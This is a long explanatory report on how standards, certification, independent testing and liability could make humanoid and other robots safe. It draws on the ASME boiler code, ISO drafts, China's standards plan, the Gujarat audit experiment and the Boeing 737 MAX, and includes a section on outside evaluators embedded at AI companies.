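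One of the main rules limited the steam pressure. Steam at pressure *P* pushes the two halves of a cylindrical shell of radius *R* apart with a force of 2*PR* on each metre of its length. Two walls of thickness *t* hold the halves together, so the stress in the steel is *PR*/*t*. The highest permitted pressure was:

*P* = *StE* / *Rf*

Here *S* is the strength of the steel and *E* is the strength of the seam as a fraction of the plate's. The factor of safety, *f*, was 5 for new boilers, so the shell should burst only at five times its working pressure.

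A boiler shell might have a radius of 0.75 metres, 10 mm plate with a strength of 380 newtons per square millimetre, and a seam 80% as strong as the plate. It should burst at about 40 bar, so the code, which required a safety factor of 5, allowed 8.1 bar. A maker that used a factor of 4 could offer the same 8.1 bar with 8 mm plate and save a fifth of the steel. Customers would notice the lower price, but few could judge the smaller safety margin. A careful maker acting alone would therefore have lost sales to cheaper boilers, much as a robot maker might if it adopted stricter contact limits than its rivals.

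Boiler explosions became much rarer over the following decades, although steam pressures rose. The code was only one reason. States made it compulsory, inspectors and insurers checked the boilers, and steel improved. Engineers had also been running boilers for more than a century and could calculate when a shell would burst. Nobody has a comparable formula for when a learned controller will do something dangerous, so robot makers have a harder job than the ASME committee had.

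### What a shared standard changes

If a standard defined a stop test for humanoids, a warehouse company could directly compare results from five makers, and a supplier of joints or brakes could design one part to suit all five. If a robot fell on somebody, a court could compare the maker's testing with what the industry had agreed was adequate. A regulator could refer to the test instead of inventing one.

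Rivals would also find it harder to undercut a careful maker. If large buyers wrote the standard into their contracts, a maker that launched before meeting it would lose orders. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, that loss could deter makers as a fine would, but only if buyers insist on the standard and somebody checks the results.

A standard can also discourage safety improvements, because a maker gains little by making its robots safer than the standard requires when customers already accept that level as safe. ISO's limit of 280 newtons for a blow to the chest remains in force, even though later experiments suggested a limit of 110 newtons.

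### How ISO turns a proposal into a standard

An industry usually tells its national standards body that it needs a standard, and that body contacts ISO, as ANSI's *Developing Standards within ISO* explains. The text then goes through five main stages:

1. Proposal. The countries on the relevant committee vote on whether to start, and several of them must offer experts.
2. Working draft. A group of experts writes the text.
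3. Committee draft. The countries on the committee comment, and the experts revise it.
4. Draft international standard. All of ISO's national members have three months to vote and comment.
5. Final draft. The members vote yes or no, and ISO publishes the standard if it passes.

At the fourth stage, ISO requires two-thirds of the committee's participating countries to vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast to be against. The robotics committee has 33 participating countries. If they all voted and nobody else did, 22 votes in favour would meet the first condition, but nine against would block the draft. The need for broad agreement makes standards more credible but slower to write.

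ISO's planning guide allows three years for a project by default and two for an accelerated one. Robot committees have taken much longer. The last revision of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, took nearly eight years. The committee responsible for ISO 13482, the safety standard for service robots, began revising the 2014 edition in November 2021, according to *Robotics*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. The vote on the draft international standard closed three years later. ISO registered the final draft in July 2025 but had not published the standard by autumn 2026.

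Committees can shorten the wait by publishing a provisional document. ISO did this with ISO/TS 15066, which gave makers force limits nine years before the full standard included them, although the limits rested on weak data. A provisional stop test for humanoids would probably be useful too, even if its data were also weak, as long as the committee set a date for reviewing it.

### What exists for robots that balance

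Existing standards did not fully cover balancing robots. According to the proposal for a new standard, posted by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots. ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial workplaces. A humanoid carrying bins in a factory therefore had no standard of its own.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists it as a committee draft, the third of the five stages. Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the drafting, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. That would mean publication in mid-2028, at least a year after Agility intends to deliver the first Digit 5 robots. If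 the work takes as long as the revision of ISO 13482 has taken so far, the standard will appear in the second half of 2030.

| ISO document | What it covers | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots, for private and commercial use | Final draft |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft |
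| ISO 26058-1 | Other mobile robots in such workplaces | Working draft |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft |
| ISO 26264-1 | Data for training and testing humanoids | Working draft |

Makers are selling humanoids in growing numbers. Robotics & Automation News cites a forecast of more than 50,000 shipments in 2026, and *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites one of about 82,000. The lower forecast is probably too low, because Chinese makers had already shipped more than 40,000 by the end of June, according to *完善标准体系，引领人形机器人产业行稳致远* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese business newspaper 第一财经.

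Meanwhile, buyers bear much of the risk. AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) reports that companies often name missing rules and standards as a barrier to using humanoids, and that users must currently accept the risk of injury and damage from falls. *Machines mobiles autonomes* (2026), from INRS, the French institute for safety at work, warns that some autonomous machines on sale carry a declaration of conformity although the technology has not fully settled.

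ISO 25785-1 will leave gaps even after publication. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. A humanoid that stocks supermarket shelves after closing could fall under it, but the same robot working among shoppers would not. For public settings, the draft refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482, but ISO's summary of the new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, does not mention balance. The draft also leaves out hazards from freezer work, dangerous loads such as acids, and robots that a person steers by remote control the whole time. A separate Part 2, on installing these robots for a particular job, has not yet been written.

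Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) advises buyers to define where the robot will work, what it will do and whom it will meet before they talk to a maker. Otherwise they may choose the wrong standard.

Other organisations have covered parts of the subject. The American safety organisation UL has standards for consumer and commercial service robots (UL 3300) and for safety cases for self-driving vehicles (UL 4600). ASTM, an American body known for test methods, has worked on a test of how well a legged robot withstands a push. The engineers' association IEEE spent 18 months studying humanoids and produced a plan for future standards. *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, by Prather, a director at ASTM, summarises that study. It proposes that ASTM, IEEE and the US measurement institute NIST define how to measure stability, while ISO and national bodies set rules for what a robot must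 do when it becomes unstable. The proposal favours Prather's own organisation, but it would make sense, because a committee can agree on how to measure a fall before it agrees on how many falls are acceptable.

### Who writes the text and who pays

Companies have good commercial reasons to help write standards. Novanta says that taking part gives it "early visibility into emerging market expectations" and a chance to help shape the standard. The working group on balancing robots meets for several days at a time, and smaller groups draft text between meetings. ISO funds its central office from national subscriptions and sales of standards, but the experts who write the standards often cover their own expenses.

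An engineer who attends three four-day committee meetings a year for three years and spends one day a week on drafts would use about 175 working days, or some nine months. A large company can easily spare that time, but a start-up with ten engineers probably cannot. Established makers could then write requirements that their own robots already meet and a newcomer's do not. But they also know most about how robots fail, so paying for other people to attend is better than excluding them, which would make the standards worse.

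Users are the people most likely to be missing from the committees that write robot standards. ISO's robotics committee lists four outside organisations that follow its work: the IFR, the European robotics association euRobotics, IEEE and a world federation of engineers. None is a trade union, a consumer group or an organisation of older people. National delegations may include people from such groups, and the committee exchanges documents with other committees on ergonomics, assistive products and technology for independent living. But an expert on assistive products may not know how a frail person feels when a robot comes up from behind.

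People who do not sit on a standards committee also have to pay to read the standards it writes. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) costs 227 Swiss francs, and it is one of several standards that apply to a robot arm. The price is trivial for a manufacturer but may deter a worker who wants to check whether a robot's safety fence is in the right place. Free access would remove some of the income that funds the writing of standards, so governments or the industry would have to replace it. At the very least, ISO could publish the safety limits and test methods for free and sell the rest.

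### China's plan for 100 standards

China is moving faster. On 24 August 2026 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a draft plan for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028 (*China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, People's Daily Online, 2026). The draft was open for public comment until 23 September. ISO's robotics committee, by comparison, has published 34 standards for all kinds of robot. *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见* (周, 2026) lists six areas for the Chinese standards: common foundations, computing, limbs and components, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. The ministry also wants every humanoid to have a unique identifier, and more than 200 companies to promote and use the standards.

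Some standards are already finished. In October the market regulator approved six national standards, including one on how humanoids perceive their surroundings, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). Daimon, a robotics company, helped to write them. On 16 November the ministry issued five more standards, covering powered joints, robot hands, training sites, training data and a scale of capability from L0 to L5, according to 中金在线's *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026).

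None of the five November standards is mainly about protecting people near the robot. The capability scale grades perception, decision-making, movement and cooperation, but a robot could score well on all four and still fall on someone. Standardized joints and hands should make robots cheaper and easier to repair, but they could also spread a design fault to many brands.

第一财经 argues that China should turn its lead in production into more influence over standards. Chinese makers shipped 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, yet China has one vote at ISO, the same as Sweden. Chinese experts can still lead projects there, and they led the one for the first international standard on legged robots, which ISO published shortly before September. If China's safety standards arrive years before ISO's, foreign buyers may adopt them simply because most robots already follow them.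 Early standards based on good measurements would benefit everybody. But if they conflict with ISO's later text, makers will have to test twice or sell different robots in different countries.

### Prescribing a design or a result

A committee can tell makers how to build a robot or what the robot must achieve. A design rule might require a humanoid to kneel within two seconds of a stop command, while a rule about results might require it to reach a position it can hold without power and to hit nobody on the way.

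Federico Vicentini, head of product safety at Boston Dynamics, argues that standards should prescribe the result, stability, rather than the way a robot achieves it. Balancing robots of different shapes may need different ways to become stable. A humanoid can crouch, a robot dog can lower its belly to the floor, and a two-wheeled robot can put down a stand. A rule requiring kneeling would make no sense for the last two, and it would discourage makers from inventing something better. Novanta describes the ISO group's aim in similar terms.

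The boiler code shows how a design rule can lag behind technology. The first edition banned overlapping seams along the length of shells more than 36 inches (91 cm) across, a sensible response to hidden cracks. It also did not let a welded seam carry the load on its own, because welds were then unreliable. Welding improved quickly, but the code did not accept fusion-welded boiler drums until 1931.

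Design rules do have an advantage, because an inspector can check a seam by looking at it. To check a result, somebody has to devise a test, run it often enough and decide what counts as a failure. If the standard only required a humanoid to "stop safely", each maker could interpret the phrase in its own favour. Boston Dynamics also has the staff to prove that an unusual design works, while a small company might prefer to be given a design to follow. A committee can serve both by requiring a result, defining the test and describing one design that it accepts as sufficient. Makers could then follow that design or use the test to show that their own is at least as good.

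### Safe states and falls

Under a standard for stopping, laboratories would need to measure how often a robot falls after a stop command, how long it takes to become stable, and how far its body can reach if it falls. They would give the command at every point in a step, with and without a load, and on several types of floor.

A maker needs about 3,000 stops without a fall to show with 95% confidence that a robot falls in fewer than one stop in 1,000. At one stop a minute, the test takes 50 hours, which any serious maker can manage. But a robot that stopped ten times an hour and fell in one stop in 1,000 would still fall about once every 100 hours, so the standard would also have to specify how much floor to keep clear around the robot.

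吴 (2026) reports in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* that the published standard on legged robots measures how well they cope with stairs, slopes and obstacles, and how well they complete tasks. Those tests help buyers, but they don't cover stopping, and a robot that climbs stairs well may still topple when somebody presses the stop button. ISO 25785-1 is the natural place for a stop test. Until that standard is finished, a maker can test on a dry floor with good grip and publish an excellent figure, while a rival that tests on wet concrete will look worse even if its robot is better.

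### Tests for learned controllers

Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements. A standard would have to define which mistakes count as dangerous and measure how often the controller makes them in a fixed set of staged scenes, including cluttered rooms, half-hidden people and harmful instructions.

Standards committees have started with the data that developers use to train and test humanoids. ISO's *Humanoid robot datasets — Part 1* describes a working draft on the quality, security and privacy of that data, and one of China's November standards covers similar topics. Good records help investigators find out why a robot failed, but they do not show how often it will fail. The academic benchmarks described earlier come closer to showing that, but none has a pass mark that a regulator or a large group of buyers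 accepts.

A maker's own test is weak evidence, partly because the maker can repeat it until the robot passes. Suppose a controller makes a dangerous mistake in one scene in 1,000. Its chance of getting through 3,000 scenes without a dangerous mistake is 5%. If the maker runs the test 20 times with fresh scenes, the chance of at least one perfect run is about 64%, and the maker could publish only that run. A common standard could require makers to register every attempt in advance. The testers would also have to keep some scenes secret and replace them regularly, since developers can train a controller on any scene they have seen.

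### Re-assessment after updates

After an update, the useful measurement is how much the robot's behaviour has changed. Testers would put the old and new versions through the same scenes and compare how often each makes a dangerous mistake. If the old version makes one such mistake per 1,000 encounters, they need about 18,500 encounters with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. At one encounter every ten seconds, that takes about 51 robot-hours per version. A maker could do this for every major release, though probably not for every weekly fix.

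UL 4600 requires developers of self-driving vehicles to keep the safety case up to date as the vehicle changes. Humanoid makers have no agreed threshold for when a change requires new tests. Retraining the walking software clearly does, unlike correcting a spelling mistake on a screen, but many updates lie in between. A maker that sets its own threshold will be tempted to call an update minor when a customer is waiting for it.

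The maker also cannot force its suppliers to report changes. If the company behind a shared toolkit changes how the toolkit detects people, every robot that uses it may suddenly behave differently. A small maker has little power to demand notice from a supplier the size of Nvidia, but a standard could require notice if all the supplier's customers cited it in their contracts.

### Contact limits for children and frail people

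The force and pressure limits for industrial robots assume adult workers. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) does not cover places that may be open to the public, to people of all ages, or to adults who are not there for work.

Applying the adult limits to children would allow a robot to hit a child faster than an adult. The formula for contact speed gave the bracket-handling arm a limit of 0.58 metres per second against an adult's chest, which has an effective mass of 40 kg. If a child's chest has an effective mass of 15 kg and nothing else changes, the limit rises to 0.69 metres per second, because a lighter body moves away more easily and the peak force at a given speed is lower. To prevent this, the committee would also have to lower the force limit for children, and it needs data to decide by how much.

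Those data are hard to collect. Researchers cannot ethically hit children harder and harder until it hurts, as they did with adult volunteers, so they would have to rely on injury records, crash-test dummies and computer models. A push too gentle to bruise frail people may still knock them over and break a hip. A limit based on pain alone would not prevent such falls, so the tests should also measure how far a push moves somebody who is standing.

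ISO has a working group on contact data, and the new ISO 13482 will deal with physical contact between service robots and people. But the committee's remit excludes toys, so it would not cover a small humanoid sold as a toy. A home-robot maker could set its own cautious limits, but few could pay for the research, and rivals could use the results for free. Older people and parents should help decide how much risk is acceptable, which is another reason to bring them onto the committees.

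### Security

A security test would check whether an intruder on the customer's network can move the robot or disable its protective stop. A standard could also set a deadline for makers to fix serious flaws and a minimum number of years they must supply fixes after a sale.

Robot makers can draw on the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, which includes some security requirements, and on IEC 62443, which covers industrial networks in general. European committees have also been drafting EN 50742 on the security of machinery. INRS notes that this standard must apply to everything from cordless screwdrivers to lifting platforms, so it is unlikely to cover a humanoid's balance in much detail. Makers still lack a minimum security level for sites where robots of several brands share a network.

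One firm's good security cannot make up for another's weak security. If four of the five robot makers supplying a warehouse fix a flaw within a week and the fifth takes 90 days, an intruder can get into the network through the fifth maker's robots until it does. If the warehouse operator required all five to meet the same standard, none would have to pay for protection before its competitors did.

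### Signals between different makers' robots

Robots that share an aisle could send one another messages about how quickly they can stop with their current load, how much room they need, and whether they are in the middle of a step. A standard would have to define these messages, set a maximum delay, and specify which robot goes first and what a robot should do when no message arrives.

VDA 5050 and ISO 21423 cover ordinary robot traffic but leave safety to other standards, so a humanoid that might fall has no standard way to signal a cart to stay four metres away. Even if it did, each robot would still need its own sensors.

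A signal that only one maker's robots can interpret is useless to other makers' robots. Makers could agree on signals in pairs, but ten makers would need 45 agreements, and an eleventh would need ten more.

People need consistent signals too. Digit 5 uses lights and sounds to show where it will move next. If another brand used the same flashing light to mean it had stopped, a worker could mistake a moving robot for a stopped one and walk in front of it. HRI4Humanoids' *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots* is a survey for a group that hopes to standardise how humanoids use distance, touch, gaze, pointing, gestures, sound and timing. The group was still gathering expert opinion when it issued the survey, so agreed signals are probably some way off.

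### Common incident records

A useful record would include injuries, falls and near misses, along with the software version and the load. It would also include the hours the robots had worked, so that readers could calculate incident rates.

Humanoid makers have no common form for reporting incidents, unlike American driverless car companies. China has begun work on one thing such reporting needs, a way to identify each machine. The Beijing government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes a service that can assign every humanoid an identity and follow it from development to recycling. Investigators could then trace a robot's history even if it had changed owners before injuring somebody. The identity would be more useful if the service also recorded falls and injuries.

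If only one company publishes its incidents, it may be punished for its honesty. Suppose two makers each run their robots for a million hours, and each has 40 collisions with people, including two that send somebody to hospital. If one maker reports all 40 and the other reports only the two that led to hospital visits, the first maker's robots will look 20 times as dangerous. A shared definition of an incident would remove that difference if both makers applied it honestly. Makers would still fear that an injured person's lawyer will use the records in court, and some may refuse to share near misses until they know how courts will treat those records.

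## Certification and independent testing

A standard specifies how makers should test a robot, but they can still test carelessly or leave out a bad result. With certification, an outside body checks the robot and issues the result under its own name.

### From application to certificate

Suppose a company wants to certify a humanoid that carries bins in a warehouse without a fence. The company and the assessor first agree on the robot's stated use and requirements. For ordinary industrial robots, TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, lists UL 1740 as a main standard in the United States, CAN/CSA Z434 in Canada and ISO 10218 in Europe. The humanoid is harder to certify because the standard for balancing robots is still a draft. The company and the assessor would have to devise their own stop test, and the company has an incentive to propose one that its robot can pass.

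The assessor then reviews the risk assessment, circuit diagrams, performance-level calculations and manual. From these documents alone, an engineer can find serious mistakes, such as two safety channels that share one power supply. Laboratory tests on one or a few robots come next. Technicians might run the stop tests described earlier and unplug a sensor to see whether the controller detects the fault.

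The robots tested in the laboratory may be better than the ones customers receive, so many schemes include a factory inspection. The inspector checks that the parts match the approved design and that workers test each robot before it leaves. If the robot passes, the assessor issues a certificate that names the model, the standards and any conditions of use.

Surveillance means that the inspector returns, often once a year, and may take robots from the production line for new tests. Small samples miss most production faults. If 5% of the robots had a badly fitted brake, testing three would find a bad one only 14% of the time. The inspector would have to test 59 to have a 95% chance of finding one. The maker's own records of testing every robot are therefore more informative, provided the maker keeps them honestly.

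The company must also report changes to the design, and the assessor decides which tests to repeat. This suits a machine that changes every few years. If a humanoid gets new walking software every month, the company and the assessor need to agree in advance which updates can be released without a new assessment.

Some certificates involve fewer steps. The simplest type of scheme in ISO/IEC 17067, an international guide to certification schemes, covers only tests on a sample, while type 3 adds later checks at the factory. SGS, a Swiss testing company, used type 3 for a robot arm made by Fairino. Its certificate lists two North American robot standards and one on the electrical equipment of industrial machinery. One condition is that the arm should work inside safety fences whenever its collaborative functions are off, so using it without fences in that state would fall outside the certification.

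### What the certificate covers

A buyer who asks for proof that a robot is safe may receive any of these:

- **A declaration of conformity**, in which the maker itself states that the robot meets the legal requirements. In the EU, makers of most machinery can sign one and attach the CE mark without involving an outside assessor.
- **A component certificate**, which covers a part such as a laser scanner or a safety controller.
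- **A certificate for the whole robot**, which covers a stated use under stated conditions.

A component certificate can be correct but give the buyer little information about the robot. In the Siemens humanoid cell described earlier, for example, the light curtain and safety controller were highly reliable, but this did not establish a performance level for the complete stop function.

Marketing can blur these differences, and SGS lists "support marketing claims" among the benefits of its robot testing. In February 2026 SGS gave the Chinese company Dobot a "Verification of Conformity" for its CR 30H arms. According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), the document confirmed that the arms met all the cybersecurity elements of ISO 10218-1. The check is useful, but cybersecurity is a small part of the standard. A buyer who noticed only the names of SGS and the standard could easily assume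 that SGS had also tested how the arms stop.

A humanoid called Mornine shows how much a buyer still has to ask. In September 2025 its maker, AiMOGA Robotics of Wuhu in China, announced that TÜV Rheinland had certified it for the European market. AiMOGA Robotics' *World's First* (2025) calls it the first humanoid certified in both hardware and software under the EU framework. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports the company's description of each certificate:

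| Certificate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Machinery (CE-MD) | Mechanical, electrical and functional safety in design and development |
| Radio equipment (CE-RED) | Electromagnetic compatibility and signal stability of the wireless modules |
| EN 18031, Parts 1 and 2 | Cybersecurity and data protection |

EN 18031 covers the security of connected radio equipment and personal data, not the software that decides where Mornine walks and what it picks up. Only the machinery certificate bears on whether Mornine could fall on somebody, and no safety standard for balancing industrial robots had been published at the time. Before relying on that certificate to use Mornine near people, a buyer should ask which requirements TÜV Rheinland applied, and for what use.

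### Why buyers must be able to tell certificates apart

In the earlier warehouse example, the safer of two brands was worth about $9,600 more per robot each year. Suppose buyers cannot judge a robot for themselves, and half of all makers are careful and always obtain a certificate. A demanding laboratory passes 10% of careless makers' robots, while a lax one passes 90%.

If every certificate came from the demanding laboratory, 91% of certified robots would be the safer kind. A buyer would pay up to about $8,730 a year more for a certified robot than for an uncertified one. Careless makers would get that higher price only one time in ten, so being careful would earn a maker about $7,850 more per robot each year on average.

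If buyers can't tell the laboratories apart, careless makers will go to the lax one. Only 53% of certified robots are then the safer kind, so a buyer would pay about $5,050 extra for a certified robot. Careless makers get that premium nine times in ten, so being careful earns a maker only about $500 more. If careful testing cost $2,000 per robot each year, it would be worthwhile in the first market but not in the second. Even careful makers might then choose the lax laboratory if it were cheaper, and the demanding one would lose its customers.

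A large buyer can read the standards and conditions on a certificate and look up its number to check that it is still valid. SGS, for example, treats the Fairino certificate as valid only while the arm appears in its online directory. A family choosing a home robot is unlikely to make these checks. Laboratories also sell assessments of very different scope. UL Solutions both certifies to robot standards and evaluates functional safety, so a buyer can't learn much from a familiar logo alone.

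Governments can help by vetting testing laboratories. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, recognises laboratories for a limited range of work and a limited time. Its *Certificate of Recognition* (2021) for a laboratory in Munich was due for renewal after about five years. This recognition may not cover the hazards that matter most for a humanoid. TÜV Rheinland, which is also recognised, says its mark shows compliance with electrical and fire safety regulations.

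### When the maker pays the assessor

A robot's maker usually chooses and pays the laboratory that assesses it. A laboratory that fails a robot may lose the client to a competitor, but one that passes a dangerous robot suffers only if somebody traces an accident back to its tests. Competition can therefore push laboratories to be less strict, as it can with makers.

A strong market position may protect a laboratory from this pressure. SGS says it carries out 85% of certification projects involving industrial and collaborative robots. If that is right, a maker that dislikes its verdict has few other laboratories to turn to. A small laboratory with one big client is much more exposed to the pressure.

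The best evidence on what happens when firms pay their own assessors comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment with 473 industrial plants. The state required these plants to have their pollution audited, and each plant normally hired its own auditor.

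The researchers randomly chose 233 of the plants for a different system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers then repeated a random sample of about a fifth of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot from their chimneys. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so incompetence cannot explain the earlier results.

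The plants' pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

Laboratories that test robots are probably much more honest than Gujarat's auditors were, since the large ones have international reputations to protect, so the gains would probably be smaller. The incentive is similar, though, and repeat tests would be easy to adopt for anything measured, such as a stopping time or a contact force. Judgements are harder to re-check, such as whether the staged scenes for a learned controller were varied enough. The experiment also introduced its changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

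Another difference is that the plants had to accept an audit, and the regulator could punish them for the result. A robot maker that seeks certification voluntarily could refuse a randomly assigned assessor and go without a certificate. Large buyers could prevent this by buying only robots certified under the common scheme. A levy could pay for the assessments. At $100 on each of 50,000 humanoids, it would raise $5 million, enough for 50 assessments at $100,000 each.

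### The Boeing 737 MAX

The conflict remains under government approval if the government relies on the maker's own staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners, but according to Good Morning America, a programme mandated by Congress delegates some of the work to manufacturers such as Boeing. Delegation makes sense because a maker's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could not repeat all their work.

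The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. Its new flight-control function, MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings triggered it more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. A single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, a weakness that engineers design out of a robot arm's protective stop.

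In its preliminary findings, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) identified "inherent conflicts of interest" among the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA. It also found that Boeing had concealed crucial information and that FAA managers had rejected safety concerns from the agency's technical experts.

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), adds that Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, replied that the aircraft was "compliant and not safe". The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, took the crashes as clear evidence that the whole regulatory system was flawed. That may go too far, since the report also acknowledges that aviation had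 become much safer over the previous two decades. But the case shows that an experienced regulator that depends heavily on the maker for information can certify a product with a fatal design fault.

The MAX was also the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, and the agency approved it by amending the existing certificate. A robot maker that sends out frequent updates could likewise accumulate many small changes whose combined effect nobody has examined.

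Reports from machines in use can reveal faults that certification missed, if they reach the right people. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS activated wrongly on the same aircraft. The crew regained control by cutting power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving, but the captain's log entry did not mention this step, so the next crew lacked information that could have helped them.

### Outside evaluators at AI companies

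Product laboratories mostly test finished designs, but AI companies have recently tried having outside evaluators work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished product is not enough for AI, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its release.

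In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic does not pay METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their employees.

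Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. The terms quoted by Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* let Anthropic demand redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

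However, outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the full report, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

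OpenAI grants narrower access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

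Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Critics told NPR that OpenAI's new AI safety programme falls far short of the "employee-like access" that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

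| | Typical product certification | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The maker | Not Anthropic | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| What the assessor checks | A product against a standard | The company's models, practices and risk reports | OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour |
| What the public can read | The certificate, rarely the test report | Reports with redactions | A report with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
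| Result of a bad assessment | No certificate | Public criticism | Public criticism, full findings to a board committee |

The AI evaluators depend less on the company's money than most product certifiers do, and they can publish their reasons. But they have no agreed pass mark, a bad report does not by itself keep a model off the market, and they need the company's permission for continued access. Robot certifiers could easily adopt the evaluators' right to publish what a company refused to show them. Buyers would then know if a robot maker had withheld its fall tests.

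### When a certificate changes what makers do

In the two-maker prisoner's dilemma, launching early earned a maker 2 more than testing fully, whatever its rival did. Suppose some customers insist on a certificate, and losing their orders would cost the maker *V* in profit. A fully tested robot always passes, while a hastily tested one fails with probability *f*. Testing fully is then the better choice if:

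*fV* > 2

If orders from customers who ask for a certificate are worth 5 and the laboratory fails half of all hastily tested robots, the expected loss is 2.5, which is more than the 2 needed. If the laboratory fails only one in ten, the orders would have to be worth more than 20. If they are worth only 1, even a laboratory that fails every hastily tested robot makes no difference.

A laboratory is more likely to catch a robot that was developed too hastily if its income doesn't depend on the maker, if others re-check its work, and if its tests cover the robot's main hazards, which for a humanoid include falls as well as faulty wiring. The certificate also has to lapse when an update changes the robot's behaviour. Otherwise, a maker could test one version carefully and sell another.

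The value of the orders a developer can win with a safety certificate depends on who requires one. A warehouse company has good reason to require one, because its own workers are at risk. Pavement delivery robots mostly endanger pedestrians, so the requirement would have to come from a city that issues permits, an insurer or a legislature.

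## Liability and insurance

Liability can protect people who had no say in buying the robot, such as pedestrians who share a pavement with delivery robots. If courts make companies pay for injuries their robots cause, companies have a financial reason to prevent those injuries, even when no customer asks for a safety certificate.

Suppose a safeguard costs $50 per robot and prevents accidents that would cause $80 of harm on average. A maker that pays for all the harm saves $30 by fitting the safeguard. If the maker expects to pay for only half the harm, the safeguard would save it $40 and cost it $50, so it leaves the safeguard out. Fitting the safeguard saves the maker money only if it expects to pay for more than 62.5% of the harm.

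The maker can compare the two figures itself, so no official needs to know them. Liability also applies to the maker's rivals, so in the two-maker game it would make launching early more expensive for both companies, as a fine would.

### Careless makers and defective products

Under fault-based liability, or negligence, an injured person has to prove that the maker was careless. If a safeguard costs 50 and prevents 80 in harm, leaving it out would probably count as careless. The maker would then have to pay the 80, so it would do better to fit the safeguard. Under strict liability, the maker pays for the harm even if it was careful, so it would again fit the safeguard, because 50 is less than 80.

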